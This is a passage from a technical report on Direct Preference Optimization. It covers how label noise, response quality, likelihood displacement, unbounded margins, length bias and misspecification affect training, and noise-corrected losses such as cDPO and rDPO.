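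| Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 69.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 51.1% | 46.1% | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |

In four of the six rows, performance fell more over the first 20 points of noise than over the next 20. This may be because Liang and colleagues chose their learning rate and β on the data without added flips and kept them for the noisy runs, which favours the first column. The 90.6% also comes from an already published model, not from their own run. Across the experiments, more flips made DPO worse, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the task and was largest for summaries.

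Unlike Gao and colleagues, neither of these teams started from clean labels. Flipping labels at random corrects some of the existing errors, so the total error rate is lower than the sum of the two rates. If 25% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 20% of all labels would bring the total to 35%, and flipping 40% would bring it to 45%. The results in the columns headed 40% may therefore come from labels that are close to random.

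Two general-purpose remedies failed in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Raising β did not reduce the harm and sometimes made it worse, while more dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, clearly lowered performance. Discarding pairs with a small difference in reward worked better when errors were more common in close pairs. For those errors, a confidence threshold of 0.8 improved results at every noise rate, although it removed more than half of the data. The filter did not help with labels flipped uniformly at random, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. It used the same reward model that defined the correct labels, so a developer's own filter would probably work less well.

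### Poor data and the starting model

Even with correct labels, DPO can produce a bad result if the responses are poor. Poor text can enter through the SFT data, where it affects the reference model, or through the preference pairs.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested how the quality of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data affects DPO. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large to write film reviews, with a sentiment classifier providing the reward. In one condition, they mixed text from the untuned model into the SFT data. After DPO on the same correctly labelled pairs, the policy that started from good SFT data clearly outperformed the one that started from poor data.

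When all the SFT data was poor, β = 0.01 gave better results than β = 0.1. In a second test, on HH, Wu and colleagues added rejected responses to the SFT data, and the best β fell as the share of these responses rose. This makes sense because there is less reason to stay close to a poor reference model. The test does not show what happens when the preference pairs contain poor responses.

### Good chosen responses matter most

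Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, directly varied the responses in the pairs. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had been through SFT only. They collected five responses to each prompt, and a reward model ranked these from best to worst. The prompts came from UltraFeedback (41,633) and Open Assistant 2 (4,603), a public collection of conversations. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs.

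| Chosen / rejected response | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Best / worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best / second best | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| Second best / worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Middle / worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Second worst / worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |

When UltraFeedback pairs consisted of the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected, replacing the rejected response with the second best lowered the score by 2.9 points, while replacing the chosen response with the second worst lowered it by 10.7. Even the poorest pairs improved the AlpacaEval score, but they could damage other abilities. On Open Assistant 2, training on the two worst responses lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, from 74.3 to 66.5.

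Lowering the quality of the chosen response also narrows the quality gap between it and the rejected response, so Pan and colleagues ran further tests on UltraFeedback to separate the two effects. Improving the chosen responses raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was nearly constant, while widening the gap raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical.

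Their theoretical argument is weaker than the experiments. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

Pan and colleagues point out that if β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, this policy equals π_w. They take this as a sign that the chosen responses limit how good the policy can become. At the usual β of 0.1, however, the exponent is 10, so the policy favours whatever is more common among chosen than rejected responses much more strongly than π_w does. The independence assumption also fails for a typical dataset, because the label depends on comparing the two responses.

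A comparison with SFT supports this more directly. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on only the best UltraFeedback responses and reached a win rate of 35.8%, close to the 36.5% from DPO on best-versus-worst pairs. Most of the gain on this benchmark therefore came from seeing good responses. DPO still did better on IFEval (77.4 against 74.1) and on TruthfulQA (62.2 against 57.1), which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

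Including responses from the model being trained helped more when the chosen responses were good. When the model's own responses made up 10% of the data, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with high-quality chosen responses, and from 25.8% to 27.7% with low-quality ones.

### Why the widest gap is not the best choice

One way to build preference pairs is to generate many responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest, as the builders of the Apertus dataset did. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that this method works poorly when the number of responses is large. As they increased the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200, its results fluctuated or declined.

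To find a better rule, Xiao and colleagues generated 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation s of the rewards. They then picked seven responses by reward: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to μ − 2s, μ − s, μ, μ + s and μ + 2s. For each of four starting models, they trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings, making 84 policies in all. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for four of the pairings.

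| Starting model | Highest / lowest | Highest / μ − 2s | μ + 2s / μ − 2s | Highest / μ + 2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, after SFT | 16.8% | 19.1% | 19.5% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43.1% | 48.1% | 48.2% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B, after SFT | 15.9% | 19.6% | 18.1% | 8.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 33.5% | 34.2% | 32.6% | 19.8% |

Replacing the lowest-reward response with one whose reward was two standard deviations below the mean improved all four models, by 0.7 to 5.0 points. Choosing between the highest-reward response and one two standard deviations above the mean mattered less, and the better option varied by model. Pairing the highest with the lowest gave the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues read as a possible sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may also be so obviously bad that the policy learns little from rejecting it.

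The last column shows the results for near-ties in which both responses are among the best available. The win rates are far below those of the other pairings, and within about 2.5 points of the results from pairing the lowest response with one at μ − 2s, where both responses are among the worst. Good chosen responses therefore help only if the rejected ones are clearly different, a condition that Pan and colleagues also accept. When two rewards are this close, the reward model may have ranked the responses in the wrong order, so the low win rates probably reflect both ambiguity and wrong labels.

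Pan and colleagues got the best results when they used the worst response as the rejected one, but Xiao and colleagues did not. The number of candidates probably explains this apparent disagreement, since the worst of 5 responses is usually much less extreme than the worst of 200. Xiao and colleagues' final rule fits both results, because it takes the highest-reward response from the whole set as chosen and the lowest-reward response from only five as rejected.

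## Failures that occur with correct labels

DPO can fail even when every label is correct and the responses are good. The chosen responses can lose probability, the margins can grow without limit, and the policy's answers can become much longer than those in the data. The policy can also drift towards responses that no pair covers, or rank responses wrongly because the network cannot represent the reward behind the labels. Researchers have proposed separate remedies for these problems, but only some of them reweight the pairs.

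### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends only on the margin u, so it can fall while both responses in a pair become less likely. Suppose a prompt has just three possible responses and β is 0.1:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Third response | Margin u | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.161 | 0.616 |
| Policy B | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.161 | 0.616 |

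Suppose policies A and B both make the chosen response ten times as likely as the rejected one, so their losses are identical. But policy B has halved the probability of the chosen response and now usually gives an answer that appears in no preference pair. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this drop in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

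Displacement happens because the two responses share the policy's parameters. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of their log-probabilities. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, worked out the effect of one small gradient step on the pair it trains on. In log-probabilities, their result is

change for the chosen response ≈ s · (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻)
change for the rejected response ≈ s · (g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²)

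where s is the learning rate times β · σ(−u), and the dot product g⁺·g⁻ measures how far the gradients overlap. If g⁺ has length 1, g⁻ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, the dot product is 1.2. The chosen response's log-probability then changes by −0.2s and the rejected one's by −2.8s. The margin grows although both responses lose. This can happen only if g⁻ is longer than g⁺ and the two overlap enough.

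Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur even with short responses and a small dataset. They trained each model with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt used a statement from the Persona dataset, to which the model replied with a single token of agreement or disagreement. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen / rejected token | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
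|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can teach it to answer "Yes" because of how it scores tokens. A language model stores a vector for every token and scores each token by taking the dot product of that vector and the model's internal state. Training on this pair moves the internal state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose one direction represents strength of denial, with "No" at 2, "Never" at 3 and "Yes" at −2. The difference is 2 − 3 = −1, so the update reduces denial and raises the score of "Yes". The subtraction cancels whatever the two tokens have in common, and the remainder may have little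 to do with the chosen token's meaning.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. A hidden embedding is the internal state from which the model predicts the next token. If H⁺ is the sum of these embeddings over the chosen response and H⁻ the sum over the rejected one,

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

This resembles the condition for a fall in Jian and colleagues' formula, with embeddings in place of gradients. A high score predicts displacement, and computing the score takes one pass over the dataset and no training. To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a model on each group. Chosen responses gained probability in the groups with low scores and lost more probability as the score rose. Two other measures of similarity,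 the number of edits separating the texts and the similarity of their last embeddings, did not predict displacement.

### When safety training reduces refusals

In the most worrying result, DPO made models that already refused most unsafe requests refuse less often, even though the preference labels favoured refusals. Razin and colleagues had each model generate two responses to each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts. They labelled refusals as preferred, using a judge model to identify them and a reward model to break ties. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

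In Razin and colleagues' experiment, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the other's, and some of that probability went to answers that complied. Training only on pairs of two refusals reduced refusals, and so did training only on pairs of two harmful answers.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but displacement returned beyond that. Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is a large loss, but a developer can reduce it by collecting more varied responses. DPO caused no displacement when the responses came from a diverse set of other models and were labelled by people. Razin and colleagues also point out that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement is probably benign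 in many ordinary uses. It is most dangerous where a small change in meaning matters, as it does between refusing and complying.

### Losses that protect the chosen response

The simplest change to the loss adds an SFT term, a constant times −log π_θ(y⁺|x), which directly rewards the policy for making the chosen response likely. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, this term also prevented the drop in refusals, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

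DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies such a term only when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model:

loss = −log σ(u − βλ · max(0, log [π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_θ(y⁺|x)]))

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the three-response example, the penalty is zero for policy A, so its loss stays at 0.616. With λ = 5, policy B's loss rises to 0.790, so policy A now has the lower loss. However, the penalty protects only the chosen response's probability. If that probability stays the same, any probability the rejected response loses must go to other responses.

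Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, blame a different asymmetry, which they find by differentiating the loss with respect to the two responses' probabilities rather than their logarithms. The loss is more sensitive to the rejected response's probability by a factor of π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_θ(y⁻|x). If the chosen response has a probability of 0.30 and the rejected one 0.03, that factor is ten, and it grows as the model learns to favour the chosen response. Their method, Balanced-DPO, reweights the gradient to even out the contributions of the two responses.

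Gradient imbalance cannot explain the displacement that Razin and colleagues saw with single pairs if Ma and colleagues' own assumption holds. A network computes probabilities from scores, and Ma and colleagues' theorem shows that DPO raises the chosen response's score by as much as it lowers the rejected one's. They also assume that the gradients of different responses' scores barely overlap. Under that assumption, a step on one pair always makes its chosen response more likely. Gradient imbalance may still matter when many pairs compete for probability on the same prompt.

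Jian and colleagues propose bilevel optimisation, in which one training problem contains another. The inner problem is SFT on good responses, and the outer problem is DPO with two penalties, one for moving away from the best SFT loss and one for pairs where g⁻ is longer than g⁺. According to the formula above, a step on a pair can lower the probability of its chosen response only if g⁻ is longer than g⁺. The method does not learn a weight for each pair, unlike bilevel methods that do so with meta-gradients.

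Their motivating example used the question "11 × 12 = ?". They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on five correct and five incorrect answers, leaving out the model's most likely answer. DPO raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered that of the incorrect ones, as intended, but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer. The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were as follows.

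| Accuracy on GSM8K | Before training | SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then bilevel method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.3% | 44.3% | 35.4% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.1% | 50.5% | 49.6% | 54.4% |

DPO undid all of the smaller model's gain from SFT, and the bilevel method more than restored it. However, for the model's main weights, the SFT penalty has the same gradient as an ordinary added SFT term, so the comparison with plain DPO does not show that the bilevel structure itself caused the recovery.

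Three papers from 2026 continue the work on displacement. *Gradient-Gated DPO* distinguishes a general fall in the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses from two related patterns: probability piling up on outputs the model already favours, and severe suppression of responses that were already unlikely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance from the reference model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* suggests that pairs of similar responses may still be useful for judging small parameter changes, even if they are unsuitable for margin-based training.

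### Margins without a limit

The best margin for a pair is log [η / (1 − η)], where η is the share of careful labellers who prefer the chosen response. This margin has no upper limit. If all careful labellers prefer the chosen response, η is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the best policy gives the rejected response a probability of zero. Raising β does not prevent this, because an infinite difference in reward divided by β is still infinite.

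*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) identified a weakness in DPO's objective, which treats a unanimous preference as an infinitely strong one. Agreement among labellers is weak evidence of how much better a response is. If everyone prefers a summary without a typo to the same summary with one, DPO will treat the typo as infinitely bad. RLHF has the same problem in principle, but developers usually regularise the reward model or stop its training early, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

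Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), starts from a more general objective. RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the average log-odds that the policy's response beats an alternative, minus the KL penalty. These log-odds go to infinity as the probability of winning approaches 1. IPO replaces them with the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has an effect.

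To turn this into a loss, let h = u/β be the change in the log-ratio between the two responses. Each labelled pair gives two targets for h: 1/β if we take the responses in the labelled order, and 0 if we take them in reverse. The squared error (h − 1/β)² + h² is lowest halfway between the targets, which gives the IPO loss up to a constant:

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

IPO trains towards a shift of 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 1 nat at β = 0.5, so the target margin u is one half in both cases. If the margin exceeds the target, the gradient reverses and reduces it, whereas in DPO the weight σ(−u) shrinks but never changes sign. Suppose there are only two responses, equally likely under the reference model, and everyone prefers the first. DPO's best policy always chooses the first response, while IPO's chooses it 99.3% of the time at β = 0.1 and 73.1% at β = 0.5.

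Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference between DPO and IPO in tests that used three abstract actions instead of text. When the data put the actions in a consistent order, DPO's probability for the winner went to 1 at every β they tried, and its probability for an action that never won went to 0. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. These tests show that the mathematics works as intended, but not that IPO produces a better language model.

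Evidence from language models is less favourable to IPO. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with several losses. IPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 11.8%, compared with 15.1% for DPO. One possible reason is that IPO sets the same target margin for every pair, which *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues is too large for near-ties and too small for pairs with a clear winner. This criticism applies to datasets with one label per pair. If several labellers judge a pair and split 70 to 30, the average target falls to 40% of the full one.

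A finite target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a pair can reach zero IPO loss and still be in the wrong order if the reference model favoured the rejected response by more than 1/(2β). In the worked example from the section on the DPO loss, the reference model favoured the rejected response by 8 nats. At β = 0.1, IPO would stop after shifting the margin by 5 nats, leaving the rejected response ahead by 3. Limiting the margin does not prevent displacement either, because the loss still depends only on the difference between the two responses, and Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO.

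### Answers that grow longer

Chosen responses are only slightly longer than rejected ones in HH (79.6 tokens against 75.7 on average) and TL;DR (37.9 against 35.2). Yet Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that models trained on these datasets with DPO gave answers about twice as long as those in the data. They trained Pythia-2.8B with three values of β, and lower values produced longer answers.

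A small bias in the labels would not by itself explain so large an effect. The effect may be partly because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. If the policy raises the log-probability of each token by 0.01 nats, a 100-token response gains 1 nat and a 200-token response gains 2. Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between implicit reward and length on responses in the dataset, but on responses that the trained policy wrote, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in implicit reward. The preference for length therefore appears mainly outside the training data, so measuring preference accuracy on held-out pairs would not reveal it.

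Their remedy subtracts α|y| from the reward in the original objective, where |y| is the response's length in tokens. Repeating DPO's derivation gives

loss = −log σ(u + α|y⁺| − α|y⁻|)

With α = 0.01 and u = 0, a pair's weight in the gradient is σ(−1) = 0.27 if the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. Park and colleagues describe this as a separate learning rate for each pair, which this report calls a pair weight.

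At the same β, the length term made answers much shorter without a significant change in win rate, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour longer answers. Plain DPO with β = 0.5 also gave fairly short answers, but models trained with the length term and a lower β matched them in length and had win rates close to 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on TL;DR. In a longer run on HH, plain DPO's answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch, when its win rate also peaked. The model trained with the length term kept improving for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. These results come from one 2.8-billion-parameter model and two datasets.

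SimPO, which Meng and colleagues proposed, averages over tokens instead of summing, and drops the reference model, which also saves memory:

loss = −log σ(β · log π_θ(y⁺|x) / |y⁺| − β · log π_θ(y⁻|x) / |y⁻| − γ)

The constant γ is a target margin, the minimum amount by which the chosen response should lead. Meng and colleagues recommend a γ of 0.5 to 1.5 and a β of 2.0 to 2.5. This β is far above the usual value for DPO because averages per token are small. For example, if the chosen response has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −48, and the rejected one has 30 tokens and a log-probability of −45, the averages are −1.2 and −1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the number inside σ is 2 × (−1.2 + 1.5) − 0.5 = 0.1, which is positive even though the rejected response is more likely as a whole.

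Meng and colleagues argue that the average log-probability is closer to what guides a model when it writes. After DPO, the chosen response had the higher average in only about half of their training pairs. They also compared the losses under the same conditions, using Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | After SFT: length-controlled | After SFT: raw | Instruct: length-controlled | Instruct: raw |
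|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 8.4% | 6.2% | 17.1% | 14.7% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 26.8% | 24.9% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| DPO with Park and colleagues' length term | 17.4% | 12.8% | 27.3% | 24.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 34.8% |

The length term improved only the length-controlled scores, as expected of a correction for length. SimPO improved both the length-controlled and raw scores, so its advantage probably doesn't come from length alone. Removing the division by length from SimPO led to longer and worse responses. However, DPO does not always lengthen responses. On the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average response length was 1,899 before preference training, 1,837 after DPO and 1,825 after SimPO.

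SimPO drops both the reference model and the KL penalty, so it relies on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the policy from drifting. Its loss also depends on the difference between the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, which can grow while both averages fall. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) keeps DPO's general form but changes how a response's extra length counts in the likelihood. It reports answers 10% to 40% shorter, with better performance.

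### Responses that no pair covers

In the three-response example, policies A and B had the same loss because no pair included the third response. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example for IPO, where infinitely many policies minimise the loss. The data fix the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses that labellers compared, but don't constrain the probability of the third. RLHF's objective does constrain that probability, because the KL penalty covers every response the policy might generate.

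In practice, the probability that DPO gives to uncovered responses depends on how the network generalises and where training starts. Ma and colleagues illustrate the risk with a simulation of 100 possible responses. When the pairs came evenly from all 100, DPO's largest updates could fall far from both the responses the model usually gave and the ones labellers preferred. When the pairs came from the model's current distribution, DPO behaved much like a balanced loss. This supports using online DPO, where a response that starts to gain probability will soon appear in a labelled pair.

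### Networks that cannot fit the reward

DPO can fail even with complete coverage if the network is too limited. The derivation of DPO assumed that the policy could be any distribution over responses, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) studied what DPO learns when no setting of the parameters matches the true reward, which statisticians call misspecification. DPO then finds the closest reward that the network can express, and which reward is closest depends on how often the dataset compares each pair of responses.

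Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It can therefore make the first response likelier only by making the second, which is the best, less likely. Training starts at θ = 0, with all three equally likely. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and there are unlimited numbers of them. With β = 1, the results are:

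| | First (reward 2) | Second (reward 3) | Third (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, only first against third | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, only first against second | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

If the data compare only the first and third responses, DPO fits those comparisons perfectly but makes the best response the least likely, and the average reward falls below its starting value. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the same reversal happens when the dataset includes all three pairs but compares the first and third responses far more often than the other two pairs. The reversal does not depend on the optimiser, and more labels in the same proportions would not prevent it. RLHF with an accurate reward model avoids the reversal because it maximises the average reward directly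 and can always stay at the starting policy.

Their remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the dataset an adjustable offset δ, which training learns along with the policy:

loss = −log σ(u + δ⁺ − δ⁻) + penalty

The offsets account for the part of the reward that the network cannot represent. The penalty limits them to that part by requiring that they leave the direction of RLHF's first step unchanged. The proof that this method recovers the RLHF policy holds only for large β, when the policy stays near the reference model.

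Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO, 32.6% after DPO-Positive and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, the gap between DPO (46.6%) and AuxDPO (52.0%) was smaller. These large gains do not prove that misspecification was the cause of DPO's lower accuracy, because an offset for each response could also absorb labelling errors or stop the policy from fitting individual pairs too closely. It is also unknown how often such reversals occur in a network with billions of parameters, which is far more flexible than the one-parameter example.

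### What a pair weight can fix

A pair weight w scales a pair's whole gradient, so it cannot change the balance between the chosen and rejected responses or add a missing response. Its usefulness therefore depends on the failure.

Weights can reduce displacement by removing the pairs that cause it. Razin and colleagues' filter does this by giving pairs with low CHES scores a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. But if a pair's own update lowers the probability of its chosen response, a smaller positive weight only reduces the drop. Raising that probability requires an extra term in the loss, as in DPO-Positive, or separate weights for the two responses.

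Giving a pair a smaller constant weight delays the growth of its margin but does not stop it. For a single pair under plain gradient descent, a large margin grows with log(wt), where w is the weight and t is the number of steps, so cutting the weight to a tenth lowers the margin at a given step by log 10, or about 2.3. A weight that falls to zero at a chosen margin would stop the pair from increasing its own margin further, although training on other pairs could still increase it. IPO would then reduce the margin back towards the chosen value, which would require a negative weight in DPO.

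Of these problems, length bias is the best suited to weighting. A weight that depends on the margin and the difference in length can exactly reproduce Park and colleagues' gradient, but not SimPO's, because SimPO divides the chosen and rejected gradients by different lengths.

Reweighting cannot add comparisons that the dataset lacks. It can help a great deal when the comparisons exist but the network cannot fit them all, because weighting a comparison has the same effect as changing how often it occurs. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, putting nearly all the weight on comparisons between the first and second responses would undo the reversal: the best response would become the likeliest, and the average reward would rise to about 2.20 instead of falling. Every label in the example is correct, so the labels alone are not enough to identify this as the right weighting. Choosing the weights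 well requires a separate measure of how good the resulting policy is.

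## Losses corrected for label noise

A developer who knows how often labels flip can correct the DPO loss without knowing which labels are wrong. Two early methods, cDPO and rDPO, do this with one noise rate for the whole dataset. Later methods try to identify unreliable pairs, using either the policy's margins or extra information about each pair.

Let L(u) = −log σ(u) be DPO's loss on one pair, where u is the margin under the recorded label. Flipping the label changes the loss to L(−u), and the two losses differ by exactly the margin:

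L(−u) = L(u) + u

### cDPO: a finite target for each pair

Eric Mitchell, one of the authors of the DPO paper, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a note in 2023. It treats every label as correct with probability 1 − ε and flipped with probability ε:

loss = (1 − ε)L(u) + εL(−u) = L(u) + εu

With cDPO, the pair's weight in the gradient becomes σ(−u) − ε. This reaches zero at u = log[(1 − ε)/ε], which is 1.39 for ε = 0.2 and 2.20 for ε = 0.1. Above that point the weight is negative, so the update lowers the margin. Like IPO, cDPO gives each pair a finite target margin, which stops a single label from pushing the margin up without limit.

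However, cDPO doesn't undo the effect of flips on the average label. In the earlier example, random flips at a rate of 0.2 left the better response with 74% of the labels and lowered DPO's optimal margin from 2.20 to 1.05. With ε = 0.2, cDPO in effect flips the labels a second time, so its target probability is 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644, which corresponds to a margin of 0.59. cDPO therefore protects against overfitting but further shrinks the margin for real preferences.

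### rDPO: correct on average

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the flipped loss instead of adding it. Their robust DPO (rDPO) uses

loss = [(1 − ε)L(u) − εL(−u)] / (1 − 2ε)

This loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the unflipped label. To prove it, let u be the margin under the unflipped label. The recorded margin is u with probability 1 − ε and −u with probability ε, so the average of the numerator is

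(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L(u) − εL(−u)] + ε[(1 − ε)L(−u) − εL(u)]

The two terms in L(−u) cancel, leaving [(1 − ε)² − ε²]L(u) = (1 − 2ε)L(u). Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives L(u). The proof requires ε to be correct, below one half and the same for every pair. In the example, rDPO restores the best margin to 2.20.

On a single pair, rDPO behaves very differently. The identity above turns its loss into

L(u) − εu / (1 − 2ε)

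With ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is L(u) − u/3, which has no lower bound. It is −3.3 at a margin of 10 and −10 at a margin of 30. The pair's weight is σ(−u) + ε/(1 − 2ε), so at this ε it never falls below one third, however large the margin. The same minimum applies to pairs with flipped labels, so they keep pushing the model towards the wrong response.

The pulls from similar pairs with opposite labels balance only if those pairs share parameters. A model that fits pairs one by one can keep lowering the loss by pushing every margin in the direction of its recorded label. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO could degenerate without the weight that shrinks as a pair's margin grows, and rDPO brings back part of that problem.

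The correction also makes the loss noisier. The standard deviation of a pair's loss over random flips, calculated from Chowdhury and colleagues' variance formula, is about 0.67 times the size of the margin at ε = 0.2 and 2.4 times at ε = 0.4. They prove that rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels when the policy's log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, apart from a normalising term. Their proof assumes bounded parameters, which rules out runaway margins. For neural networks, their error bound includes a term that more data doesn't remove.

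The rDPO experiment used film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. GPT-2-large wrote four continuations of each review's first 20 tokens, which gave six pairs per opening. The dataset kept 12,000 pairs with clearly different rewards, of which 10,000 were used for training, with labels flipped with probability 0.4. After 1,000 steps, rDPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. On the flipped labels, DPO reached 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. Applying the same correction to a reward model used with PPO raised the final reward from 0.78 to 0.94. But 1,000 steps of 16 pairs make only 1.6 passes over the data, so overfitting to single pairs had little time to appear.

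The rDPO paper tested values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4 on HH, where the noise rate was unknown and no flips were added. Accuracy was highest at 0.1. GPT-4 then compared responses from trained Llama-2-7B models with the dataset's chosen responses. Relative to the SFT model, the win rate improved by 51.2% with rDPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with cDPO. The value of ε was chosen for rDPO and reused for cDPO, which may do better with another value.

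### When ε is unknown or wrong

Let ε̂ be the noise rate that a developer assumes, and q the share of recorded labels that favour the better response. With unlimited data, the best value of p is

cDPO: ½ + (q − ½)(1 − 2ε̂)
rDPO: ½ + (q − ½) / (1 − 2ε̂)

The table gives the best margins for the same example, in which the true noise rate is 0.2, q is 0.74 and the margin without noise would be 2.20.

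| Assumed noise rate ε̂ | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.39 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 3.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | No limit |

rDPO corrects only part of the effect of the noise if the assumed rate is too low, and overcorrects if it is too high. At an assumed rate of 0.3, the target probability is 1.1, which is impossible, so the margin grows without limit even with unlimited labels. This problem starts at an assumed rate of 0.26 in this example, but at only 0.206 for a preference that 99% of careful labellers share. Underestimating the rate is therefore much safer than overestimating it.

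The published range of 20% to 40% is an unsafe guide to setting ε in rDPO because it includes conflicts that the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for. ε should cover only the additional flips, which may be why ε = 0.1 worked best on HH.

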